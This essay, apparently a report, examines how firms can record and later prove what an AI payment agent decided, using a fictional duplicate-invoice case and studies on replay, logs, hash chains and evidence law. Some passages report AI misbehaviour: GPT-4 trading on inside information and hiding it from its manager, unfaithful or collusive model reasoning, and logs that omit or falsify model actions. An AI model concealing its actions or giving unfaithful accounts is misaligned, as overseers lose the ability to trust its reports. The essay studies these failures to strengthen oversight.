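Evidence of the human's part in the decision is lost in the same way. In the forum discussion, Royce Priem separates lasting facts, such as the existence of an override, from what the reviewer saw and whether intervention was still possible. Priem argues that documentation written afterwards cannot recover the second kind of information. That is slightly too strong, since a screenshot in an email or a dated report might show what was on the controller's screen. But those would also be records from the time, even if they were made for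 another purpose.

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas's essay in The Regulatory Review, describes a fictional firm that has not captured this state. The firm uses an AI tool to rank customer complaints, and a reviewer asks why one complaint received a low priority. The firm can supply an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record that links the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final ranking. Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, concludes that the inquiry then has to rely on inference and narrative. The distributor is in much the same position if it can produce only a policy on AI payments and a log entry without a name.

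### Whether replay can restore the decision

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how often a company that kept the model version, prompt and data could run an agent again and get the same decision. Khatchadourian, a researcher at IBM, ran seven language models 4,705 times on three synthetic finance tasks with 50 cases each: sorting compliance alerts, checking trades against portfolio limits and handling data errors. Each model received the same case several times, with the setting that controls randomness meant to be at its minimum. A case counted as repeatable only if every run produced the same decision.

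The four frontier models, from Anthropic and Google, repeated their decisions on 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the task, but repeated their sequence of tool calls (the look-ups and other actions leading to a decision) on only 20% to 70%. One much smaller model was almost perfectly repeatable, but mainly because it gave the same answer to nearly everything. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the compliance alerts and was right on 38% of them. Khatchadourian detected no correlation between repeatability and accuracy across 21 combinations of model and task, though that is too few to rule out a moderate one.

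Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a later study, drops the portfolio task because its test data were inconsistent. Without that task, the range for the frontier models' decisions in the earlier results is 64% to 94%. The later study also reports that requests to Anthropic's models never included the randomness setting, although the logs recorded it as zero. In some runs, the software may also have filled in a default decision when it could not read the model's answer. The earlier figures are therefore rough, and newer models have since replaced the ones they describe.

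Khatchadourian tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in July 2026. Each model ran three times on each of 100 synthetic cases, and 570 of the 600 runs had records complete enough to use. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for their case. The shares that followed the most common full path, including the inputs and results of every tool call, were 52% and 45%.

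The 94% and 95% come from a different measure than the old models' scores, so they don't by themselves show a large improvement. If two runs out of three agree, the new measure gives that case a score of 67%, while the old one counts it as a failure. An average of 95% over three runs means between 7% and 15% of cases had at least one differing decision, depending on whether two runs or none agreed. For 94%, the range is roughly 9% to 17%. On the older, stricter count, the new models would therefore score about 83% to 93%, which is inside the corrected range for the old models.

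An AI agent can reach the same decision with different evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 examined the same data error three times, called the same four tools in the same order and each time decided to refer the error to a person. In two runs, its search of earlier fixes found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. In the other, it worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. An auditor who saw only the decision and the names of the tools would not know which evidence the agent had when it decided.

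Replay works better when the task leaves the model little freedom. Khatchadourian also gave two smaller models, running locally rather than on a vendor's servers, a reconciliation task with four fixed steps. In all 99 groups of eight runs with usable records, the decision, the wording and the path repeated exactly. A distributor could make its decisions easier to replay by keeping a copy of the model and prescribing each look-up, but it would have to do both before the decisions were made.

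Even records that agree perfectly with each other can be incomplete or repeat the same mistake. In another test, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each, then all the calls. The records still agreed perfectly because they were all missing the same calls. Checking for required tools caught the deletion in only half of the records. Comparing them with a separate record from the part of the software that carried out the calls caught it in all of them. In the same set of runs, one model gave the same wrong answer three times, ordering an investigation of a $20 difference when the rule required it to refer anything of $10 or more to a person.

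Replay is therefore evidence of how the system behaves, and only indirect evidence of what it did in May. If the distributor reran a disputed invoice 20 times and the agent paid it every time, that would suggest the agent tends to pay such invoices, but it would not show which purchase order the agent consulted when it first processed the invoice.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

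Ren and colleagues place an agent's reasoning and stated confidence at the bottom of their ranking of evidence, where an auditor would place management's own claims. They treat an agent's explanation for a payment as something to test against records, and several studies in their survey support that view.

In the best-known experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a trader under pressure and passed it inside information. In most runs the model traded on that information, and it usually concealed this from its manager. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is out of date as a measure of current models. In another study, researchers asked models to classify financial data and explain which inputs had mattered. The explanations did not match the inputs that had driven the answers. In one test from Alpha Arena, a contest in which six frontier models traded real money, a model's visible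 reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

A faithful explanation isn't necessarily reassuring. Ren and colleagues describe a study of pricing agents in which the model with the most faithful explanations still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated an intention to cooperate but was otherwise unfaithful. Training a trading model on its returns also shapes the reasoning it writes, which is another reason not to read that text as a log of how the model decided.

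Explanations can also influence whoever checks the decision. Khatchadourian had an automated checker decide whether a banking agent could grant a customer an expired referral offer. The checker approved 18 of 20 requests when it was given the agent's rationale, and one of 20 when it was not. Khatchadourian had selected this single case, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so the result does not show that the rationale persuaded the checker. A second checker, based on a different model, rejected every request for the expired offer with or without the rationale.

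The timing of the agent's explanation also matters. If the agent wrote a reason when it paid an invoice in May and the company stored the text, that text is a contemporaneous record of what the agent wrote. It may help show what a reviewer saw, even if the stated reason is false. If someone asks for the reason in July, the answer comes from whatever model the vendor runs by then. Unless the agent kept records of the payment, it has no more access to the May decision than the person asking.

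### How courts treated late accounts before AI

American courts have long taken a similar position on records made by people. The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what was said is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, "at or near the time" of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A court can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source, or the way it was prepared, makes it untrustworthy.

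A record can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) illustrates. After a fatal collision between a train and a car at a crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railway tried to use the statement under an earlier law on business records. The US Supreme Court held that it was inadmissible because such a report was mainly useful for litigation rather than for running a railway. The engineer had given the statement only two days after the accident, but the railway already knew it might have to pay for the accident.

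Even a report that the distributor commissions in the week it discovers the duplicates could meet the same objection. The hearsay rule keeps the distributor from using the report in place of the controller's testimony, but she could still testify in person, and the other side could cross-examine her.

The agent's output fits this scheme awkwardly. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee sees the problem as one of reliability, much as with expert witnesses. If the company offered a note in which the controller approved the 0.90 threshold as a business record, the note would therefore have to meet the "at or near the time" test. The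 agent's score of 0.93 probably would not have to meet that test, but a court might have other reasons to doubt it.

### Late additions to audit files

Auditors also prefer records made at the time for their own work. The PCAOB's AS 1215 and the international standard ISA 230 govern the auditor's files, not the company's, so the distributor breaks neither by writing its explanation in July. But both standards show how the profession weighs late records when its own conduct is in question.

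ISA 230 requires auditors to prepare their documentation promptly because notes written after the work are likely to be less accurate than notes written during it. Under AS 1215, if the file does not show that the auditors carried out a necessary procedure, they need persuasive other evidence that they did. Their spoken explanation is not enough by itself, but it can clarify written evidence. A controller who forgot to record an approval is in roughly the same position as an audit firm that forgot to record a test.

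Both standards let auditors add material after the deadline for completing the file, but auditors must record who added it, when and why. They may not delete anything after the deadline until the retention period ends. The PCAOB voted in 2024 to shorten the AS 1215 deadline from 45 days after the auditor releases the report to 14. ISA 230 ordinarily allows 60 days from the date of the report.

A late addition becomes a falsified record when the reader can't tell that it is late. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million after finding that it had issued materially false audit reports, then altered documents and given false testimony to conceal the problems. The distributor can legitimately write a memo about the threshold afterwards if the memo carries its real July date, its author's name and the reason for writing it. Dating the memo 14 May would make it a false record,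 even if everything else in it were true.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The federal courts have no special evidence rule for AI output, and the attempt to write one has stalled. Proposed Rule 707 would cover output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output is helpful, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case.

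The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces the proposal's progress. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. In May 2026, after receiving comments, the committee chose not to recommend action. In June its parent body, the Standing Committee, sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

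The disagreement is partly about whether a problem exists. The Department of Justice thinks existing rules already cover such evidence, and according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association also considers the new rule redundant. The American Association for Justice fears the rule would apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. But Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

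The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), an association of companies and defence lawyers. In the latest news, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

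The revised draft would require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and other proof would be allowed only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side. Neither requirement would matter much for the log entry of 14 May, because it records when someone changed a setting, not an AI system's judgment. They could matter if the distributor offered the agent's score, or a replay of it, as proof that an invoice was genuine. The expert would then need to know which model, prompt and data produced the score, so even under a rule about reliability, a company that had recorded them would have an advantage.

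### Objections to preferring records made at the time

Investigators can often work out why an aircraft crashed or where an embezzler sent the money, sometimes years later. They rely largely on records made at the time, such as flight recorder data, bank statements and emails, which is a reason to keep such records. Useful evidence need not come from a special decision record, though. A bank statement exists whether or not a company has an AI policy, and it is better evidence of a payment than anything the company's AI agent wrote.

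A later investigation can also correct a record made at the time. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a randomness setting of zero for requests that never included the setting, and only later examination revealed the mistake. A reconstruction from independent sources may therefore deserve more weight than a single log, particularly if every statement in it cites the record on which it rests, as Ren and colleagues propose for accounts of an agent's behaviour. A reconstruction that relies on memory where the records are missing deserves little weight.

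Records made at the time are sometimes empty or self-serving, and a timestamp does not fix either problem. A reviewer can type "checked, OK" 4,000 times, and a controller can write a memo mainly to protect herself.

Writing before the outcome is known still limits what a self-serving author can achieve. On 14 May the controller does not know whether the new threshold will lead to duplicates, fraud or nothing at all. Her memo can be vague, or it can make a specific claim, such as that she checked the payments scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 in a trial and found no duplicates. An outsider can test the specific claim and give a vague memo little weight. Judging whether the reviewers did more than click a button requires other evidence, such as how long they took and how often they disagreed with the agent.

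The remaining objection is that recording everything is expensive, intrudes on privacy and gives opposing lawyers material to use. The distributor would spend less on storage than on designing the records, protecting them from alteration and finding the right one later. At 100 kilobytes per invoice, records of all 40,000 invoices would take up about 4 gigabytes. A trading firm whose agents make millions of decisions a day would face a harder choice.

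Companies don't have to record everything, though. Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review, would limit full case files to decisions in which the model's output changes a consequential step. Bouzoukas also proposes a "proof drill", in which a team regularly picks one recent case and tries to assemble its file within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The team is still reconstructing the decision afterwards, but it works from timestamped records and has no failure to excuse. The essay includes no results from companies that have tried the drill, but a drill on a single threshold change in May would probably have exposed the missing approver.

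Privacy constrains a lender more than the distributor, because a loan file contains far more personal data than a supplier's invoice. Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, organisations should hold only the personal data they need for their purpose. A bank can reduce the conflict with record-keeping by referring to documents it already holds instead of copying them, restricting access and setting deletion dates in advance. Some conflict will remain, because an agent's notes and a reviewer's free-text comments can contain personal details that nobody planned to keep. Some laws also partly settle what to keep by requiring particular logs.

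The worry about litigation cannot be fully resolved, because a record showing that the controller saw 30 duplicates in a trial and lowered the threshold anyway will hurt the company in court. But without a record, the auditor cannot rely on the control, and the company cannot defend a controller who did her job well. A listed company must in any case keep reasonably detailed records of its transactions. A private firm whose auditor never intended to rely on its controls might rationally choose to record less, if it accepts that it may later be unable to prove whether a decision was good or bad.

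### What the distributor can and cannot rebuild

In the payment case, the company can reconstruct much of the quarter in July, but its answers about the people involved will be less reliable than its answers about the payments.

| Question | Evidence that may survive | Can the company rebuild the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments were duplicates? | The ledger, bank statements and suppliers' statements | Yes |
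| Which payments did only the lower threshold allow? | The score stored with each payment | Yes, if the log kept the scores |
| Which model version was running? | The vendor's release history | Perhaps |
| Which purchase data did the agent consult? | Earlier versions of the purchase records and a log of look-ups | Only if both survive |
| Did anyone approve the change on 14 May? | Emails, messages or a signed form | Only if one of them survives |
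| What did the approver know? | Reports that reached the approver before the change | Only in part |

The duplicates are the easiest part to establish afterwards. As long as the ledger and the outside statements survive, the company can identify the same 212 payments at any time. People's memories and interests have almost no effect on the result, and another accountant could repeat the work.

The company can also use the stored scores to calculate what would have happened at 0.95. Every automatic payment after the change with a score from 0.90 up to 0.95 would have gone to the reviewers instead. The company can only guess whether the reviewers would have caught the duplicates among them, although their record on other duplicates might inform that guess. If the log had not kept the scores, the company could run the agent again, but the new scores might put some invoices on the other side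 of 0.95.

The approval is different because much of it took place in the controller's head. Suppose the finance team finds an email with six weeks of results attached, sent to her at 9:05 on 14 May, an hour before the threshold changed. The email would prove that she had access to the figures, but not that she opened the attachment, noticed the duplicates or connected them with the threshold. She can describe all of this in July, and she may be right, but by then she has also read the report on the 212 duplicates, which may have affected what she remembers.

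## What a decision record must contain and who must be unable to alter it

In July the distributor can rebuild part of its second quarter because some bank statements, scores and emails happened to survive. A more dependable source is a decision record, a linked set of entries that covers one decision from its inputs to its effect, including any human action. A reviewer must be able to follow the decision from these entries alone, without asking the AI system or the people involved. The reviewer may still interview the controller afterwards, and can then check her answers against the record.

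### The contents of a complete record

Ren and colleagues set this test for trading agents and name five elements that a record needs to pass it. For an invoice payment, they would be:

- Time-stamped inputs: the invoice, where it came from and when it arrived.
- Reasoning: the explanation the agent gave at the time.
- The link from order to intent: the purpose, limit check and authorisation behind the payment.
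- Model version and configuration: the model, prompt and settings in force, including the threshold.
- Human intervention: who approved, changed or stopped the payment, and why.

The five elements come from a list of ten signals. The others are messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, repeated evaluation as results come in, outside records such as broker statements, and replay on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues checked which signals each published study of trading agents had recorded. Reasoning and time-stamped inputs were the most common. Only a few studies recorded human intervention, outside records, replay or the link from order to intent. The most any study recorded was three of the five elements.

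One person did this coding, often from summaries, so the details could change. Trading firms may also keep fuller records than researchers publish. But the survey contains no published example of a complete record that a firm could copy.

The five elements would leave a gap at the distributor, because none of them has to come from outside the company. A log can show that the agent ordered a payment without showing that the money left the bank. In the survey's fictional trade, the agent holds 3,000 shares by its own count, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

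The proof drill that Bouzoukas proposes in The Regulatory Review has four requirements, which only partly overlap with the five elements:

- A timestamped trail from the input to the action, including any human edits.
- A record of the system in force, with the model, its instructions, its key settings and the approval of any material change.
- The main inputs behind the outcome, with sources that a reviewer can verify.
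- A named owner, the checks that took place, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons and approval for any material change made afterwards.

The drill omits the agent's reasoning, which is a small loss, but it covers who approved material changes to the system. A payment record could satisfy the configuration element by showing the threshold of 0.90 without naming the person who chose it. A drill on the same payment would reveal that the name is missing.

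Supervisors could also run the drill by requesting one case file during a routine examination. Bouzoukas would treat a failure as a gap to fix and retest rather than as proof of wrongdoing. A pass is also limited evidence. If the company picks the case, it may pick an easy one, and even a random case reveals little about whether the other 39,999 invoices left a complete record.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

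"People controlled our agent's payments" is too vague for any record to settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows from the conditions that auditors check before they accept an engagement. Under this method, a claim needs four things before anyone reaches a verdict. The distributor could write them for its threshold as follows:

- Policy and version: under version 2 of the payment policy, the controller must approve each new threshold, by its exact value, in an approvals register before the change takes effect.
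- Scope: every change of threshold from 1 April to 30 June.
- Records and their writers: the settings log, which the payment software writes, and the approvals register, which a separate workflow system writes.
- Decision rule: what the records must show for each verdict.

Zhao allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish one violation within its scope. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

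It matters who can write to the decision record because an agent often records its own approvals. In Zhao's fictional case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. In March the agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its chat window records a confirmation under an employee's account. The firm's policy requires an approval from a separate server that names the recipient and the exact file, but the server's complete log contains no such approval. That one email contradicts the firm's claim for March, though it does not show what the employee understood or intended.

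The distributor's reviewers raise a similar problem. A click on "approve" recorded by the agent's software is weaker evidence than an approval, recorded in a separate system, that names the supplier, the amount and the bank account. An approval that names only the invoice would also cover a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

Ren and colleagues describe a design that enforces such approvals. The agent can only propose a trade, and ordinary software checks identity, limits and approvals before issuing a one-time token for that exact trade. In its developers' tests, the design accepted all eight valid actions and none of the 36 unauthorised ones. An agent that could act directly accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. Tests this small show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform in a real firm.

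### Why one record can refute a claim but not support it

Suppose the distributor claims that its agent paid no invoice twice between April and June. Two bank entries for one invoice would contradict the claim, even if other records were missing. To support the claim, the distributor would have to rule out duplicates among all payments, including any that never reached its log.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent makes 36,000 automatic payments during the quarter, all correct, and logs every one. In the second, it makes the same payments plus one duplicate that it does not log. The two logs are identical, so a reviewer who has only the log must give the same verdict on both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. A longer or more detailed log from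 the same writer would not change this.

The company needs coverage evidence, which is proof that every decision in scope has a record. It usually comes from a record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write. For payments, the distributor can check its log and bank statements against each other. This identifies payments missing from the log, as well as log entries with no matching bank payment, which indicate orders that failed or never existed.

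Each kind of action needs its own evidence that the record is complete. Bank statements can show whether any payments are missing, but not whether any threshold changes are. Someone could have lowered the threshold to 0.85 for an afternoon and then restored it without leaving an entry in the settings log. If the software records the threshold it applied to each payment, that afternoon's payment records would reveal the change.

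A single record cannot refute a claim when the violation is a failure to do something. The log entry of 14 May proves that the threshold changed, but it contradicts the claim that the controller approved every change only if the approvals register is complete and contains no matching approval. If she could also approve changes by telephone, the register could never be a complete record of her approvals, and the claim could not be decided. Nor could it be decided if the company had lost the register. Zhao would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, but would not treat the missing approval as a violation.

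These verdicts are stricter than an audit opinion because Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality. One duplicate in 36,000 payments contradicts a claim of no duplicates. A company can instead state a tolerance in its claim. A claim that no more than 0.5% of the automatic payments were duplicates allows 180, so the distributor's 212 duplicates still contradict it. Zhao has not tested the method on real disputes, and the email case is invented.

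### The record of one duplicate payment

Suppose one of the 212 duplicates is invoice 7731, for $8,940. The agent correctly pays it on 20 May. The supplier resends it on 2 June, and the agent pays it a second time on 4 June, with a score of 0.93. In mid-July the company looks for the record of the second payment.

| Field | What a complete record would hold | Writer | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|---|
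| Invoice | Both copies and their arrival times | Email server | Complete |
| Purchase data | The order, delivery record and payment history the agent looked up, as they stood on 4 June | Purchasing system | Missing: the system keeps only current versions |
| Stored notes | Any earlier note that the agent used | Agent's memory log | Missing: the vendor deleted it after 30 days |
| Model and prompt | The exact version of each | Vendor and settings log | Product name only |
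| Rule applied | Pay if the score is at least 0.90 and the amount is under $25,000 | Payment software | Complete |
| Authority for the rule | A link to the approval of 0.90 | Approvals register | Missing |
| Result | Score of 0.93, payment ordered | Payment software | Complete |
| Agent's reason | "Matches purchase order" | Agent | Complete |
| Human action | "None required" | Payment software | Blank |
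| Effect | $8,940 paid to the supplier on 4 June | Bank | Complete |

The missing purchase data matters most for finding the cause. If the payment history showed on 4 June that the company had already paid invoice 7731, the agent missed or ignored it. If the history was out of date, even a careful clerk might have paid the invoice again. Without a record of what the agent looked up, no one can prove either explanation.

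A smaller problem is that the blank under "human action" could mean either that no person had to act or that the software failed to record what a person did. Recording "none required" when no one had to act would remove the ambiguity. The entries also need a shared reference, such as a payment number, so that a reviewer does not have to reconstruct the decision again by guessing which look-up belongs to which payment.

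### The record of the threshold change

The change on 14 May was itself a decision, so it needs its own record, which each payment that depended on the change can link to.

| Field | What a complete record would hold | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Threshold lowered from 0.95 to 0.90 | Complete |
| Time | 14 May, 10:05 | Complete |
| Person who made it | A named individual's login | A shared administrator login |
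| Approver | The controller's approval of 0.90, dated before 10:05 | Missing |
| Evidence considered | Trial results for invoices scoring from 0.90 up to 0.95 | Missing |
| Reason | For example, to reduce a backlog of referred invoices | Missing |
| Governing rule | The version of the payment policy that allowed the change | Missing |
| Follow-up | When someone would check the results, and what duplicate rate would reverse the change | Missing |

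Together, the two records settle some claims about the quarter and leave others open.

| Claim about April to June | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid no invoice twice | Contradicted | The bank shows two payments of invoice 7731 |
| The log includes every automatic payment | Supported, if the log and the bank statements match | The bank is an independent writer |
| The controller approved every change of threshold | Undecidable | No complete approvals register survives |
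| One model version scored every invoice | Undecidable | The log holds only the product name |
| The agent saw that the company had already paid invoice 7731 | Undecidable | No record of its look-ups survives |

### Who controls the evidence

Even a complete record is weak evidence if the people or systems under examination can rewrite it. For the payment of 4 June, Ren and colleagues' ranking of evidence would run from weakest to strongest as follows:

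- The agent's own account, such as "Matches purchase order".
- Internal records, such as the payment log and the settings log.
- Re-performance, such as matching the invoice again by hand. Replaying the agent belongs here too, though it may not give the same answer twice.
- Outside confirmation, such as the bank statement.

The survey also places inspection of a model's internal workings between re-performance and outside confirmation, but a company that rents a model usually can't inspect it this way.

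The strongest kind of evidence may not address the question. The bank can confirm that $8,940 left the account twice, but not whether the controller approved 0.90. An internal record may be the best evidence of that approval, so a reviewer has to ask who can edit it. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account of events, however detailed.

The administrator who can change the threshold, the controller whose approval is in question, and the vendor's support staff should all be unable to alter or delete the log of the change. If one login can both change the threshold and edit the log, the log is only as reliable as whoever uses that login.

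### How a hash chain works

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data should produce a different code, and the calculation is designed so that nobody can find other data with the same code. With shortened codes, the distributor's log would work like this:

1. The software writes the entry of 14 May, "threshold changed from 0.95 to 0.90", and calculates its hash, 7c1f.
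2. The software writes the next entry, a payment, and includes 7c1f in it. It then calculates the hash of that whole entry, e04b.
3. The entry after that includes e04b, and so on. In symbols, hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the calculation and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash.
4. A reviewer later recalculates every hash and compares each result with the one stored in the following entry.

If someone adds "approved by the controller" to the May entry in July, the entry's hash changes from 7c1f and no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. The company would know that somebody had altered the log.

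A person who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by changing an entry and recalculating every later hash. The same person could delete the last few entries, and the remaining chain would still pass. The defence is to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps to the auditor every evening. A rewritten log would then produce a different hash from the one the auditor holds.

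Even with that protection, a hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or one that the software never wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's log. The harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, writes this log. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

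Logs can also lose entries without any tampering. Another harness in the study, SWE-agent, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so 19 of its 28 logs in one set of runs were missing calls the model had made. The logs contained no false entries, but they didn't show that any calls were missing. If an invoice agent had the same fault, it could propose three payments and its software could reject them all without recording the attempt.

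### A second record that the agent's software cannot write

Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Thirteen kept no such record, and three kept only a log written by that software.

Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, then had 20 people read altered and untouched logs, with three readers per log. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones.

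The researchers therefore kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file that changed. They checked the log against the ledger and the ledger against the log, as the distributor would compare its payments with the bank statements. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. It also caught all 28 falsifications that the hash chain had missed. The tests used short software tasks, not payments, and the results depend on the harness being unable to write to the ledger or bypass it.

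The company that operates the agent could still tamper with a ledger under its control. It cannot change the model vendor's copy, so that copy can be used to check the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every one was identical to the ledger's copy. They found each copy by its call identifier, so the distributor would have to store those identifiers with its payments. Its contract would also have to require the vendor to keep the copies until the audit is over.

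The vendor's copy shows the model's inputs and outputs, but not whether the information was true. If the payment software wrongly reported invoice 7731 as unpaid, the false statement would appear in both the company's log and the vendor's copy, and only the ledger or the bank statement would show the error. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The record of model traffic contained the false result, but the separate record of programs had captured the real one and exposed the change all 11 times.

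The vendor also has its own interests. If the dispute is over whether it replaced the model on 14 May, its account of which version was running is not independent, so the distributor would want its own record of the version number returned with each call.

### Storage rules for brokers and certificates for courts

Since January 2023, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records in one of two ways. They can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system whose audit trail can recreate any original that someone changes or deletes. The audit trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and, where applicable, who took that action.

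The rule doesn't apply to the distributor, and it would not have solved the problem of 14 May even if it did. The audit trail has to identify who created, changed or deleted a record, but not who approved the decision the record describes, so a broker-dealer could comply while preserving a log entry that names no approver. Ren and colleagues add that the rule leaves open whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved data, memory changes and reasoning as records.

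If the dispute reaches an American federal court, the company also has to show that its records are authentic. Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a qualified person to do this with a written certificate, so no witness has to testify about authenticity unless the other side raises a real challenge. The company must give the other side notice and a fair opportunity to object.

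Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that "produces an accurate result". The distributor's systems manager could probably certify the settings log under that rule. Certifying the agent's score of 0.93 would be harder, because the manager would have to vouch for the accuracy of a process without knowing which model version was running.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A technician usually compares the hashes of the copy and the original. If they match, the copy is genuine, but the original may still contain a false entry. Under either rule, the certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still argue that the record is inadmissible hearsay or that its contents are wrong.

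### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office's Horizon system weakens the argument for preferring records made at the time. Fujitsu supplied and ran this accounting system, which recorded branch transactions as they happened. When it showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a system that was not working properly.

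Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once kept computer evidence out of English criminal trials unless the party using it showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office wanted the rule changed because a prosecution could fail on a technical requirement. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since followed a common law presumption that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

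Subpostmasters could rebut the presumption in theory, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence they needed. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some inserted transactions could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible.

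A hash chain would have done little to prevent this. If a software fault recorded a false shortfall, the chain would have preserved the error, and a transaction that Fujitsu added through the normal process would have become another valid entry. Outside records of customers' transactions would have been more useful, along with a log of all remote sessions that Fujitsu's support staff had no ability to edit. Fujitsu kept more detailed audit data than the branches could see, but when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it described many cases in which the Post Office had prosecuted without obtaining that data.

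The distributor could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its log shows that a clerk's login was used to release a duplicate, the company might accuse the clerk without knowing that the vendor's support staff can use the same login. It should first obtain the vendor's remote-access records and let the clerk see them. Auditing standards are safer than the English presumption because they require auditors to test information that a company produces before relying on it.

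The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* says that the Horizon scandal proved the presumption flawed. The ministry asked for evidence on possible reforms in January 2025. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, called the presumption "increasingly unfit" in its response, according to Computer Weekly.

Agreeing on a replacement has been harder. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the bill that would have restored section 69, again requiring prosecutors to show that their computer evidence was reliable. That would protect defendants, but it could also revive arguments over routine evidence that nobody seriously doubts, when computers produce much of the evidence in ordinary cases.

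A second amendment, in March, was meant to avoid this difficulty. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, no reasonable challenge was possible, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it on 10 March after discussions with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, understood that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament.

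The March debate therefore left the presumption in place, and reform depended on later changes to court rules and prosecutors' guidance. Arbuthnot also wanted the minister to pursue the issue through the separate rules for civil courts, where a company and its software vendor would normally dispute a loss. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate, transcribed by Parallel Parliament, how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

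## How to show that human review was more than a signature

From April to June, the distributor's two reviewers approved without changes 3,960 of the 4,000 invoices that the agent referred to them. Even if the record of those approvals is complete, identifies the reviewer and exact payment each time, and cannot be altered, it would prove only that the reviewers entered the approvals, not that they compared any invoice with its purchase order.

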